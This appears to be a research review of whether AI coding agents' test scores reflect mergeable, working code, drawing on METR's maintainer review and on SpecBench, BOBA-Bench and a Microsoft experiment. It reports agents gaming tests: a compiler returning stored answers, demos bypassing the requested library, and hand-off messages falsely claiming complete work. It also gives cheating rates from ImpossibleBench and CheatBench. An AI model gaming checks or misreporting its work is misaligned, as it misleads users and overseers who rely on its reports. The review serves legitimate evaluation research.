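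The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but not to penalise a patch for lacking tests, because nobody had told the agents to include proper ones.

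Maintainers are inconsistent, so they would reject some patches even if all were good. To estimate how many, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. An adjusted rate of 100% means that maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human ones. METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejections.

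On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, after adjusting for maintainers' inconsistency. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would merge its work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore reject roughly 60% of the patches that passed, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the share as "roughly half".

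The adjustment treats the rejection of a human patch as noise, which may be too generous to the agents. If some of those human patches had real weaknesses, or if the projects' standards have risen since they were written, part of the 32% rejection rate reflects faults that a maintainer would want fixed in an agent's patch too. But a maintainer may also have approved an old human patch because they recognised it, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. Both the adjusted and unadjusted gaps are worth knowing, since a project that receives an agent's patch faces the unadjusted rate.

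The 68% also comes from only 47 patches. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Recalculating with those extremes gives a gap of about 15 to 29 points. The 24.2-point estimate is therefore less precise than it looks, but the direction of the gap doesn't depend on the baseline.

### Why they said no

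The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed to fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* highlights METR's finding that a meaningful share of rejections involved basic functional errors in patches that had passed the tests.

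The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so the test score rose substantially while the acceptance rate barely changed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, although it passed about as many tests as the best of them.

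*SWE-ABS* estimates that 15% to 20% of passing patches misbehave, which would explain only part of a 60% rejection rate. The two studies covered different agents and projects, so subtracting one figure from the other would be unreliable. Still, the comparison is consistent with the maintainers' account that hidden errors and poor quality both contributed to rejections.

Small objections probably explain many of the maintainers' rejections of human patches, but they don't explain most of the gap between the agents' test scores and what the maintainers would merge. METR asked the maintainers how far each patch had progressed towards something they could merge, on a scale from 0% to 100%. About 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%, including many that the maintainers had formally rejected. When METR counted an agent's patch as a success if it reached 80%, the agents' adjusted scores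 were still roughly half their test scores.

METR also expressed the gap in terms of task length, by estimating how long a person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate was about 50 minutes when completing a task meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. These estimates are less reliable than the acceptance rates because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length, and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

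### An earlier study with larger changes

METR had tried a smaller comparison in August 2025. Its *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the human developers' tests. It passed all of those tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and concluded that none was ready to merge.

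The tasks were much larger than those in the March study. The human versions of these changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 for the SWE-bench tasks, and took the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. A longer change can go wrong in more places, and projects of this kind usually require it to include tests and documentation. METR counted missing tests or documentation as a fault, whereas in March it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

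| Problem found in the pull request | Failed the human-written tests (11) | Passed the human-written tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The difference between work that passed the tests and work that failed them was large in the first row and small in the others, as one would expect if the tests measure core behaviour and provide almost no information about the rest.

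METR estimated that the four passing pull requests needed an average of 26 minutes' further work, about a third of the time the original changes took. So they were useful but unfinished drafts. The estimates are rough because METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, made them by comparing each pull request with the human version.

The August result also comes from only four passing pull requests, which is too few to establish that passing work is never mergeable. If half of all such pull requests were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. The March study was considerably better, with 95 tasks, five models and blind review by real maintainers, who said they would merge a substantial minority of the passing patches.

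### How fair was the comparison?

The March study gave the agents one attempt each and compared their work with the final versions of 47 human patches. Human contributors normally receive comments, make changes and resubmit before a patch is accepted. METR says it isn't claiming that the agents were incapable of passing review, and that better instructions could probably fix many of the quality problems.

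Evidence from ordinary use suggests that projects accept many agent-assisted pull requests only after revision. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code across 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and about 55% of those went in without further changes. Projects therefore merged about 46% of all the pull requests as submitted and another 38% after revision.

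However, the 84% isn't a fair replacement for METR's figures. The developers chose which jobs to give the agent, often refactoring, documentation or tests, and could discard a bad result before anyone else saw it, while METR's maintainers saw every passing patch. The merge rate also doesn't include reviewers' time, so a pull request merged after three rounds of comments counts the same as one that needed none.

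The maintainers in the March study lacked their usual automated checks, because METR couldn't keep these running on old versions of the projects. This could have affected the results in either direction. Normally, a formatting checker catches stray spaces and overlong lines, and the contributor fixes them before a maintainer looks. Without it, a maintainer may have rejected a patch for something a tool could have corrected. But a maintainer who can't run the code may also overlook a bug, and METR had told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests.

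METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. OpenAI's audit makes this look doubtful, since strict tests fail some good work. METR checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for this hardly changed the results. However, the 31 patches were not a random sample, and with only 27 issues the true rate of such errors could easily be as high as 15%. OpenAI's engineers also asked whether a working solution could fail the tests, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge the patch, so a working patch that failed only because of a function's name could count as wrongly rejected in OpenAI's audit but not in METR's if it was too untidy to merge.

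METR relied on only four maintainers. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether pytest's gap was larger because the project has higher standards or because its reviewer was unusually strict. In an older study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five reviewers per patch, and all five agreed on 118 patches (62%). Different maintainers would very likely have produced a somewhat different gap, although METR found a gap in all three projects.

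### Is the gap growing?

A widening gap between test scores and acceptance rates would suggest that developers were improving scores faster than usefulness. In METR's data, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. The result depends on one of only a few models, so it is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

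*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, went further and concluded from the same figures that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year. The blogger left out one model at a time, fitted a simple curve to the others and measured how well it predicted the missing model's acceptance rate. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step upwards and 0.0129 for a rising line.

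The calculation is a good reason to distrust METR's upward trend, but it isn't evidence that progress had stopped. With only four models left to fit, estimating a slope adds so much error that a flat line can predict better even when the true rate is rising. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where *Are LLMs not getting better?* also appeared, added that METR had mixed companies' top models with cheaper ones. They also pointed out that the newest model included was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and that many programmers had noticed a jump in quality with later models.

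The most serious limit on applying the March study to today's agents is the age of its models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came out in September 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research reports up to 16 November 2026, includes no repeat of the maintainer review. The nearest newer evidence is indirect. FrontierCode, which the software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes, grades later models against maintainer-written criteria. METR's *February 2026 progress report* suggests that newer models speed developers up, whereas early-2025 models slowed them down.

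Joel Becker, who co-wrote the March study, expects such gaps to close quickly. According to The Decoder, he argues that even a tenfold shortfall won't last long if AI capabilities double every three to six months. Going from 8 minutes to 50 takes between two and three doublings, or roughly 8 to 16 months at that pace. Agents in late 2026 could then satisfy maintainers on tasks as long as those on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests. But test scores will also have risen by then, and they could overstate acceptable work by just as much as before. Becker's argument also depends on acceptance by maintainers improving as fast as other measures of capability, which can't be confirmed from METR's five models.

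### A merge is also a proxy

Maintainers miss problems too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster, a claim anyone can check by timing the program before and after the change. Of 30 such changes that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement under the study's main test conditions, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests couldn't have shown that the change did anything.

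The sample is small, and speed is unusually hard to judge by reading code, since a maintainer has to run a loop to find out whether it is faster. In METR's study, maintainers caught many faults that the tests had missed, but they spent limited time on each patch and never saw the code in use. Some of the patches they accepted probably contained errors that only a customer would find.

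## What do agents build when they can see or run the tests?

In everyday work, an agent can usually run the tests that determine whether its work is finished, which it can't do on SWE-bench. Two experiments from 2026 examined what agents build under those conditions. One compared results on visible and held-out tests, where the held-out tests used the same features together. The other examined code that had earned near-perfect scores and found that the agents had often put it in the wrong place.

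### Features that pass alone and fail together

*SpecBench*, which researchers at Weco AI published in May 2026, has 30 programming tasks. They range from a reader for JSON, a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code to the core of an operating system at about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that each try one feature. The held-out tests, which the agent doesn't see, combine those features as a real user would. The specification already requires these combinations, and for every task the researchers have a reference program that passes both sets of tests.

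One task is to build a database that understands SQL, the standard language for database queries. The visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might combine all of these in one query, for example by joining employees to departments, grouping the result by department and filtering the groups. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added.

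The benchmark's main measure is a subtraction:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The gap for this database is 65 percentage points (100 − 35). The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one moves the score by about nine points, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a 65-point gap.

The researchers ran about 2,000 trials with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, which they paired with several other companies' models. In most settings, the agents ended up passing nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied much more. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two.

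Large gaps were more common in large programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. A 100-point gap means a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. The researchers suggest this is because the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of features. But code size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap in any particular project.

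Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap. A search program repeatedly prompted each agent to improve its code, and two of the three search methods favoured the version with the highest visible score. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew.

In one run, this kind of selection discarded the better program. The task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex had written a real compiler that passed about half the visible tests. A later version only recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, but the search kept it because it scored higher.

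| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database with separate features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Codex's real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Codex's compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The last row is a separate project, a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. It has a larger gap than Codex's real compiler but is clearly the better program. A program that fails both sets of tests can also have a small gap, and some of the compilers with no gap didn't work. The held-out pass rate is therefore the better guide to which program to use, while the gap measures how misleading the visible tests were.

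Claude's C Compiler passes all of an established suite of more than 900 test programs, which its developers had used to guide the work. It passed 83.3% of 299 held-out tests, but half of those came from the same suite, so that rate may overstate how well the compiler works. Most of the held-out failures came from programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Claude's C Compiler accepted them. The established suite could not have exposed this omission because it checks only that valid programs run correctly.

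### A near-perfect score from the wrong code

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, June 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft that showed another way a score can fail to reflect whether agents built the requested product. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web-page components. The original uses a toolkit called React, and the new version had to behave the same way in another toolkit, Angular.

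The agents had to deliver a reusable library, a package of components other programmers can install in their own applications. The instructions called for the components to be delivered as building blocks, "not as monolithic demos". A library does nothing on screen by itself, so the 222 tests operate a demo, a sample application that is supposed to use the library, and check that the demo's table behaves like the original.

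Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total:

- **No tests.** The agent had to decide for itself how to check its work.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the 222 tests, and its instructions described them as a development aid and not the goal.
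- **Tests without the warning.** The agent could run the same tests, but its instructions left out the warning and some other guidance.

Agents with access to the tests saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The original Fluent UI table passes all 222 tests, so a faithful reproduction would too.

The researchers then audited four features of each delivered product: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each feature, they checked whether the demo used the library's code. In some products, the library had code for the feature that appeared to work, but the demo used its own copy instead of calling the library. In others, the library had no such code.

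To check the audit, the researchers replaced the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing, then reran the tests. In one Claude run, disabling column resizing this way cut the number of resizing tests passed from 29 to 17, so the demo was using the library. In a GPT-5.5 run that had also passed all 29, the same change had no effect. The researchers repeated this for all 12 features where the audit had found unused library code, and the test results never changed. In three comparison cases where the demo did use the library, the number of passes always fell.

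| Condition | Model | Tests passed (of 222) | Features missing from the library or bypassing it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 161–222 | 6 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 4 |
| Tests without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 10 |

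Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those the demo did at least some of the library's work. The remaining run, by GPT-5.5, scored 161. That agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and it built a real library in about nine minutes.

A programmer who installs the library gets none of the code in the demo. Of the 48 features that the researchers audited in runs with tests, the library couldn't perform eight. For another 12, the library had code that the 222 tests never ran. That code might work, but the perfect score provides no evidence either way. Claude achieved both a perfect score and a fully connected library in four runs, so the task was possible.

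A user who read only the agents' hand-off messages and the scores would have had no reason to suspect the problem. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent announced that the component library was complete, although the library had no code to manage selection, sorting or resizing. In another, the agent listed sorting, selection and resizing among its reusable parts and reported that all 222 tests had passed, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

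When the tests were available, the agents skipped some supporting work, such as writing their own tests, even in the well-connected libraries. In all three of its runs without the tests, Claude included the file needed to publish the library as a package, wrote 10 or 11 test files and turned on strict checking for type errors. In its six runs with the tests, it never included the publishing file, wrote no tests of its own and turned on strict checking once. GPT-5.5 also wrote its own tests only in runs without the tests. Part of the difference in packaging arose because Claude used a different set-up tool, but its choice of tool also changed when the tests were available.

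The agents without tests didn't build demos, so they had nowhere to put a second copy of a feature. Ma and colleagues wrote demos for those six libraries by hand and connected them to the library code. This weakens the comparison, because the absence of bypassed features in those runs is partly a result of the experiment's design.

Counting only features missing from the library altogether gives a fairer comparison. Eight of the 48 features audited in runs with tests were missing, compared with at most one of the 24 in runs without tests. (The audit counts keyboard navigation as present in one Claude library, although according to an appendix the library had no code for the arrow keys.) The runs show that an agent can pass almost every test without delivering what the user asked for, but the sample is too small to establish how common this is, especially since all the runs used the same agent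 product and the same component.

### Gaming a test, building only what it checks, failing to generalise

These results include three kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the agent hands in | Example | Can new tests of the same behaviour reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a test | Code that gets a pass without doing the tested work | The compiler with stored answers | Yes |
| Building only what a test checks | Code that does the tested work but neglects the rest of the request | The demo that bypasses its library | No |
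| Failing to generalise | A real attempt that works in the tested cases and breaks in others | The database that can't combine its features | Yes |

The Microsoft demos would probably pass a new sorting test, because they can sort. Someone has to inspect the code, or install the library in another application, to discover that the sorting is in the wrong place. Held-out tests exposed both the stored answers and the faulty database, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which failure came from cheating.

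*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark that makes cheating easy and compares several ways to detect it. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection very little.

*SpecBench* calls the whole gap reward hacking, which usually means earning a high reward without completing the intended task. The paper argues that the held-out tests add no requirements, so a genuine solution would pass them too. But an agent can know about a requirement and still be unable to meet it, and the paper itself says the SQL failure wasn't deliberate.

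Suppose an agent builds a database that handles each feature correctly in 90% of cases. If the errors are independent, a query that combines three features will work about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and one that combines five will work about 59%. Tests of single features would pass 90% of the time, which is 17 and 31 points higher than the rates for the combined queries, even though the agent never saw a test. If the agent can then run the single-feature tests and fix each failure, it may raise its score on those tests to 100% without making the combined queries much more reliable.

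Some of the benchmark's own results point to inability as the cause of the gaps. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker models had larger gaps. If skill at exploiting tests were the main cause, one might expect the stronger models to have the larger gaps. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild whole programs from scratch, also suggests that work of this size is hard. The best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3.0% of the tasks. Newer models may do considerably better.

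*SpecBench* also gave the agents visible tests that combined features. For the SQL database, this reduced the gap from 35 points to 9, so the agent could connect the features once a test required it. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The paper concludes that some combinations were difficult to build. So the gap probably comes partly from inability and partly from fitting to the visible tests, in proportions that vary by task. *SpecBench* didn't run the agents without any visible tests, which would have helped separate the two causes.

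*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of fitting. In the study, coding agents built or improved other AI agents, using a few visible examples. In one part, the coding agent received a working AI agent and had to raise its score on an existing benchmark. The visible and held-out examples came from the same pool, so neither set was designed to be harder. On average, the changes raised the visible score by 13.1 points and the held-out score by 1.8.

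Some of that difference is luck, because the study kept the version with the best score on the visible examples. But the researchers also read the code and found that the agents had tailored it to those examples in 14 of 25 runs. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used keywords to sort tasks into the categories it had seen and followed a prepared plan for each. Its score rose by 59.4 points on the visible examples and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones. Leaving the original agent unchanged would have given a better held-out score, so inability can't explain the drop.

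The gap was even wider when agents had to build something from scratch. Eleven runs finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. As in *SpecBench*, the held-out cases covered requirements that the visible ones left out, so the low average also partly reflects agents' inability to meet those requirements. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received feedback naming the requirements it was violating, but it still violated at least one of them in eight of ten attempts to extend existing products.

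The Microsoft experiment is the hardest to explain by a lack of ability, because the same models, given the same task without tests, wrote the library code that was missing in some of the later runs. Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because a correct library would have passed the tests, the agents couldn't read the tests' code, and the instructions never made passing them the goal. It still fits the broader definition, since a run that passes all 222 tests but delivers no library earns a high score without completing the task. The disagreement is mostly about the term. There was no faulty test to correct, but a separate check that the demo uses the library would have helped.

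Ma and colleagues also leave open whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong. One GPT-5.5 run stated a plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests a deliberate choice. But the mistaken hand-off messages suggest that the agent may not have noticed what was missing. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that models which misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive in their written reasoning. That doesn't settle what caused the mistaken messages, but they can mislead a user whether or not the agent intended it.

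### How often do newer models exploit tests?

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) was an earlier attempt to isolate deliberate exploitation of tests. It changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, told the models to follow the instructions, and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems.

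The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. In a version with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, *ImpossibleBench* found that stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Later models still exploit tests, though the rates vary widely. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for another set of impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the tests in 45.0% of attempts, and in 37.5% when told not to. The corresponding rates for Mythos Preview were 37.5% and 20.0%.

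METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other publicly available model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Estimates of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered neither figure reliable.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent agents in September 2026. Phan, Yang and colleagues criticise impossible tests because a model may reasonably treat an obvious contradiction as a mistake, fix it and tell the user. Their own tasks look achievable, make clear that the agent should do the work itself, and include an opportunity to cheat. Across ten kinds of work, the average cheating rate ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

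Those averages say little about coding, because most of the tasks involve other work, such as writing stories or playing chess. In the software category, cheating meant looking for the existing fix instead of writing one:

| Agent | Software tasks with cheating | Average over all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
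| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |

An agent that scores zero here may still exploit tests elsewhere. GPT-5 also scored zero in this software category, yet it exploited tests on 76% of the impossible tasks. The two benchmarks offer different opportunities, and a model may take those in one but not the other. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planned.

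The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench*, they generally did, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On four matched kinds of non-coding work in *CheatBench*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than several later models, partly because they found fewer of the opportunities to cheat. Yet Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in the study, had the lowest overall cheating rate. Developers' training choices probably matter as well as capability.

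*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to recover an existing answer on at least some hard problems, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Models rarely did this on easy problems. Users are therefore most likely to encounter this behaviour on tasks that are also the hardest to check by hand.

Pressure for a higher score can have a similar effect. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) studied coding agents whose users push them to improve a visible score. The exploitation rate was 61.0% for GPT models and 27.3% for Claude models. In the runs with exploitation, it began at a median of round 7 for GPT models and round 10 for Claude models.

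### Should an agent see the tests?

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance but blocked only the exploits that involved editing the test files.

Tests and examples also contain useful information about what the user wants. Wang and colleagues varied the number of visible examples on two tasks, with three runs for each number. Without any examples, the average held-out score was 0 for a tool that translates scientific papers and 4.2 for one that makes slides. Two examples raised the averages to 34.3 and 33.5. With four examples, the average did not rise further on the first task and fell to 15.2 on the second, although with so few runs, chance could have strongly affected these results.

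An agent without tests can write its own, but these are often weak. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write test suites for 165 applications from written specifications, then planted faults in the applications. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. The same agents were better at building applications, which passed up to 93% of the reference tests.

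The Microsoft runs without tests fit this pattern. The agents wrote their own tests of small pieces of code, which couldn't show whether the table responded properly to clicks and key presses. In one run, Claude considered testing the table in a browser, decided its existing tests were enough, and missed 33 of the 222 behaviours.

Supplying the tests also made the agents work much longer. Without the tests, Claude stopped after 17 to 27 minutes. With them, it worked for 65 to 221 minutes and ran them 35 to 114 times. The extra work produced dozens more correct behaviours.

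For most projects, hiding every test would therefore give up too much. It is better to let the agent run tests for the behaviour it has to produce, but keep some combined tests hidden from it. Requirements that behavioural tests can't detect, such as a usable library, need a separate check. Warning the agent that the tests aren't the goal may help a little. Claude never bypassed the library when given that warning, but bypassed it in two of three runs without the warning. GPT-5.5 bypassed it in both runs where it received the warning and used the tests.

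## Why do agents report broken work as complete, and what does the next task pay?

If nobody runs held-out tests on an agent's work, a mistake it didn't report stays in the project, and the next task starts from broken code. Most benchmarks can't measure how this affects later tasks because they start every task from working code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes a benchmark from Amazon that leaves an agent's mistakes in place and keeps giving it new requests.

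### Twenty requests without feedback

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of 20 requests, from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. To make each chain, the researchers divided a stretch of a project's history into 20 changes, each with new tests. A language model wrote a description of each change from its tests and the developers' messages, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies had to agree that each description covered everything the tests required. The typical description is about 500 words, and the developers' typical change affected 73 lines.

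The agent works through a chain as follows:

1. It receives one request, in a fresh conversation, along with the project as its previous request left it.
2. It edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes and submits its work when it considers the request satisfied.
3. A separate program runs the held-out tests for that request and for all the earlier ones.
4. Whatever the result, the next request follows.

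The agent never learns the result or that it is working on a chain. It remembers nothing of its earlier requests, but it can read the code and the record of changes. A submission that fails its own request's tests counts as a silent miss, and one that breaks an older test counts as a regression. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times.

### From 95% of requests to 51% of chains

On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. A chain counted as complete if every held-out test passed after the last request. In 39% of chains, nothing failed at any point.

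| | Claude Opus 5.5 (best) | Average of ten models | Claude Opus 4.8 (weakest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request on the developers' code | 96.5% | about 95% | 94.6% |
| Requests completed inside chains | 84.0% | 74% | 66.2% |
| Chains complete at the end | 66.7% | 51% | 39.2% |
| Chains with no failure at any point | 55.8% | 39% | 27.5% |

The best and weakest models are two percentage points apart on single requests and 27 apart on chains. The single-request rates are somewhat inflated, though, because each agent's sample included only stages of a project that the agent had also reached with every earlier request passing. This left out the parts that agent found hardest.

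Inside chains, the models completed 66% to 84% of requests. These rates are lower than 95% mainly because the benchmark counts a request as incomplete while any earlier request's tests are still failing, so one unrepaired mistake can count against many later requests. In the models' first attempts, 73% of the 55,545 requests ended with all tests passing. Another 18% left an older failure in place without adding a new one, and only 9% introduced a new failure.

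A low error rate is enough to explain the 39%. Suppose an agent that has made no mistakes so far has a 4.6% chance of failing at each new request. Its chance of completing all 20 without a failure is

0.954²⁰ ≈ 0.39

In the experiment, this error rate was between 3% and 6%, depending on the model, and it didn't fall as the chains went on. With each model's own rate, the same calculation comes within three percentage points of that model's actual result. An agent with a 4.6% error rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing 100 requests without a failure. Halving that rate would raise its share of flawless 20-request chains from 39% to 63%.

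The drop from 95% to 51% alone isn't evidence that one mistake causes another. If each request had a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, only 36% of 20-request chains would be flawless (0.95²⁰).

Failures were also concentrated in certain requests. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 of the 280 chains, and all ten failed another 44. If the models had failed independently, each group would contain less than one chain on average. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The code at those points may be hard to change, the description may be easy to misread, or the test may be unfair.

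Some of the tests were probably unfair. One AI judge labelled the causes of all 4,787 failures, and a second re-ran 1,733 that the first had attributed to the benchmark or couldn't explain. The second judge labelled 795 failures, 17% of the total, as cases where the test was stricter than the description or contradicted it. No person has checked these labels, and in an earlier round two AI judges chose the same label only 55% of the time. If one failure in six came from an unfair test, the error rate would drop from 4.6% to about 3.8%, and the share of flawless chains would rise to about 46%.

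### What an unrepaired mistake does to the next request

To test whether mistakes lead to further mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta first compared requests by how many earlier requests were still failing when the agent started. The table shows the share of requests that resulted in a new failure.

| Earlier requests still failing | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of ten models | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
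| None | 3.5% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| One | 6.4% | 11.7% | 15.8% |
| Two | 8.1% | 17.6% | 24.1% |
| Three or more | 21.9% | 26.4% | 33.5% |

(The average in the first row is higher than 4.6% because it includes projects that had failed and then recovered.)

For example, suppose the next request for the invoicing program is to email every customer their invoice list on the first of the month. The agent calls the existing export function, which crashes on the first customer who has no invoices, and nobody after that customer gets an email. The feature doesn't work, even though the new code may be fine.

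However, a chain with several open failures may contain harder requests. To test this, the researchers took silent misses from earlier runs, in which each chain was one long conversation, and let the agents carry on without comment. The agents failed the next request's own tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% when the previous request had passed. The researchers then gave three of the models the same next requests, starting from the developers' working code.

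| Model | Failure rate after its own silent miss | Failure rate on the developers' code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 points |

Harder requests explain about half of the rise in failures for Fable 5 and somewhat less than half for GPT-6 Astra. The state of the code explains the rest for those two models and the entire rise for Kimi K3. The estimate for Fable 5 is imprecise enough that the true difference could be zero.

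The developers' code differed from the agents' code in authorship as well as correctness, so another comparison used only code that had passed every test so far. Eleven models continued from either their own code or the developers' code. On average, they did about one point worse on their own code. The largest disadvantage was 3.6 points, and a few models did slightly better on their own code. Most of the extra failures therefore seem to come from uncaught mistakes rather than the way agents write code. SWE-Maintain, a separate experiment, also points to uncaught mistakes.

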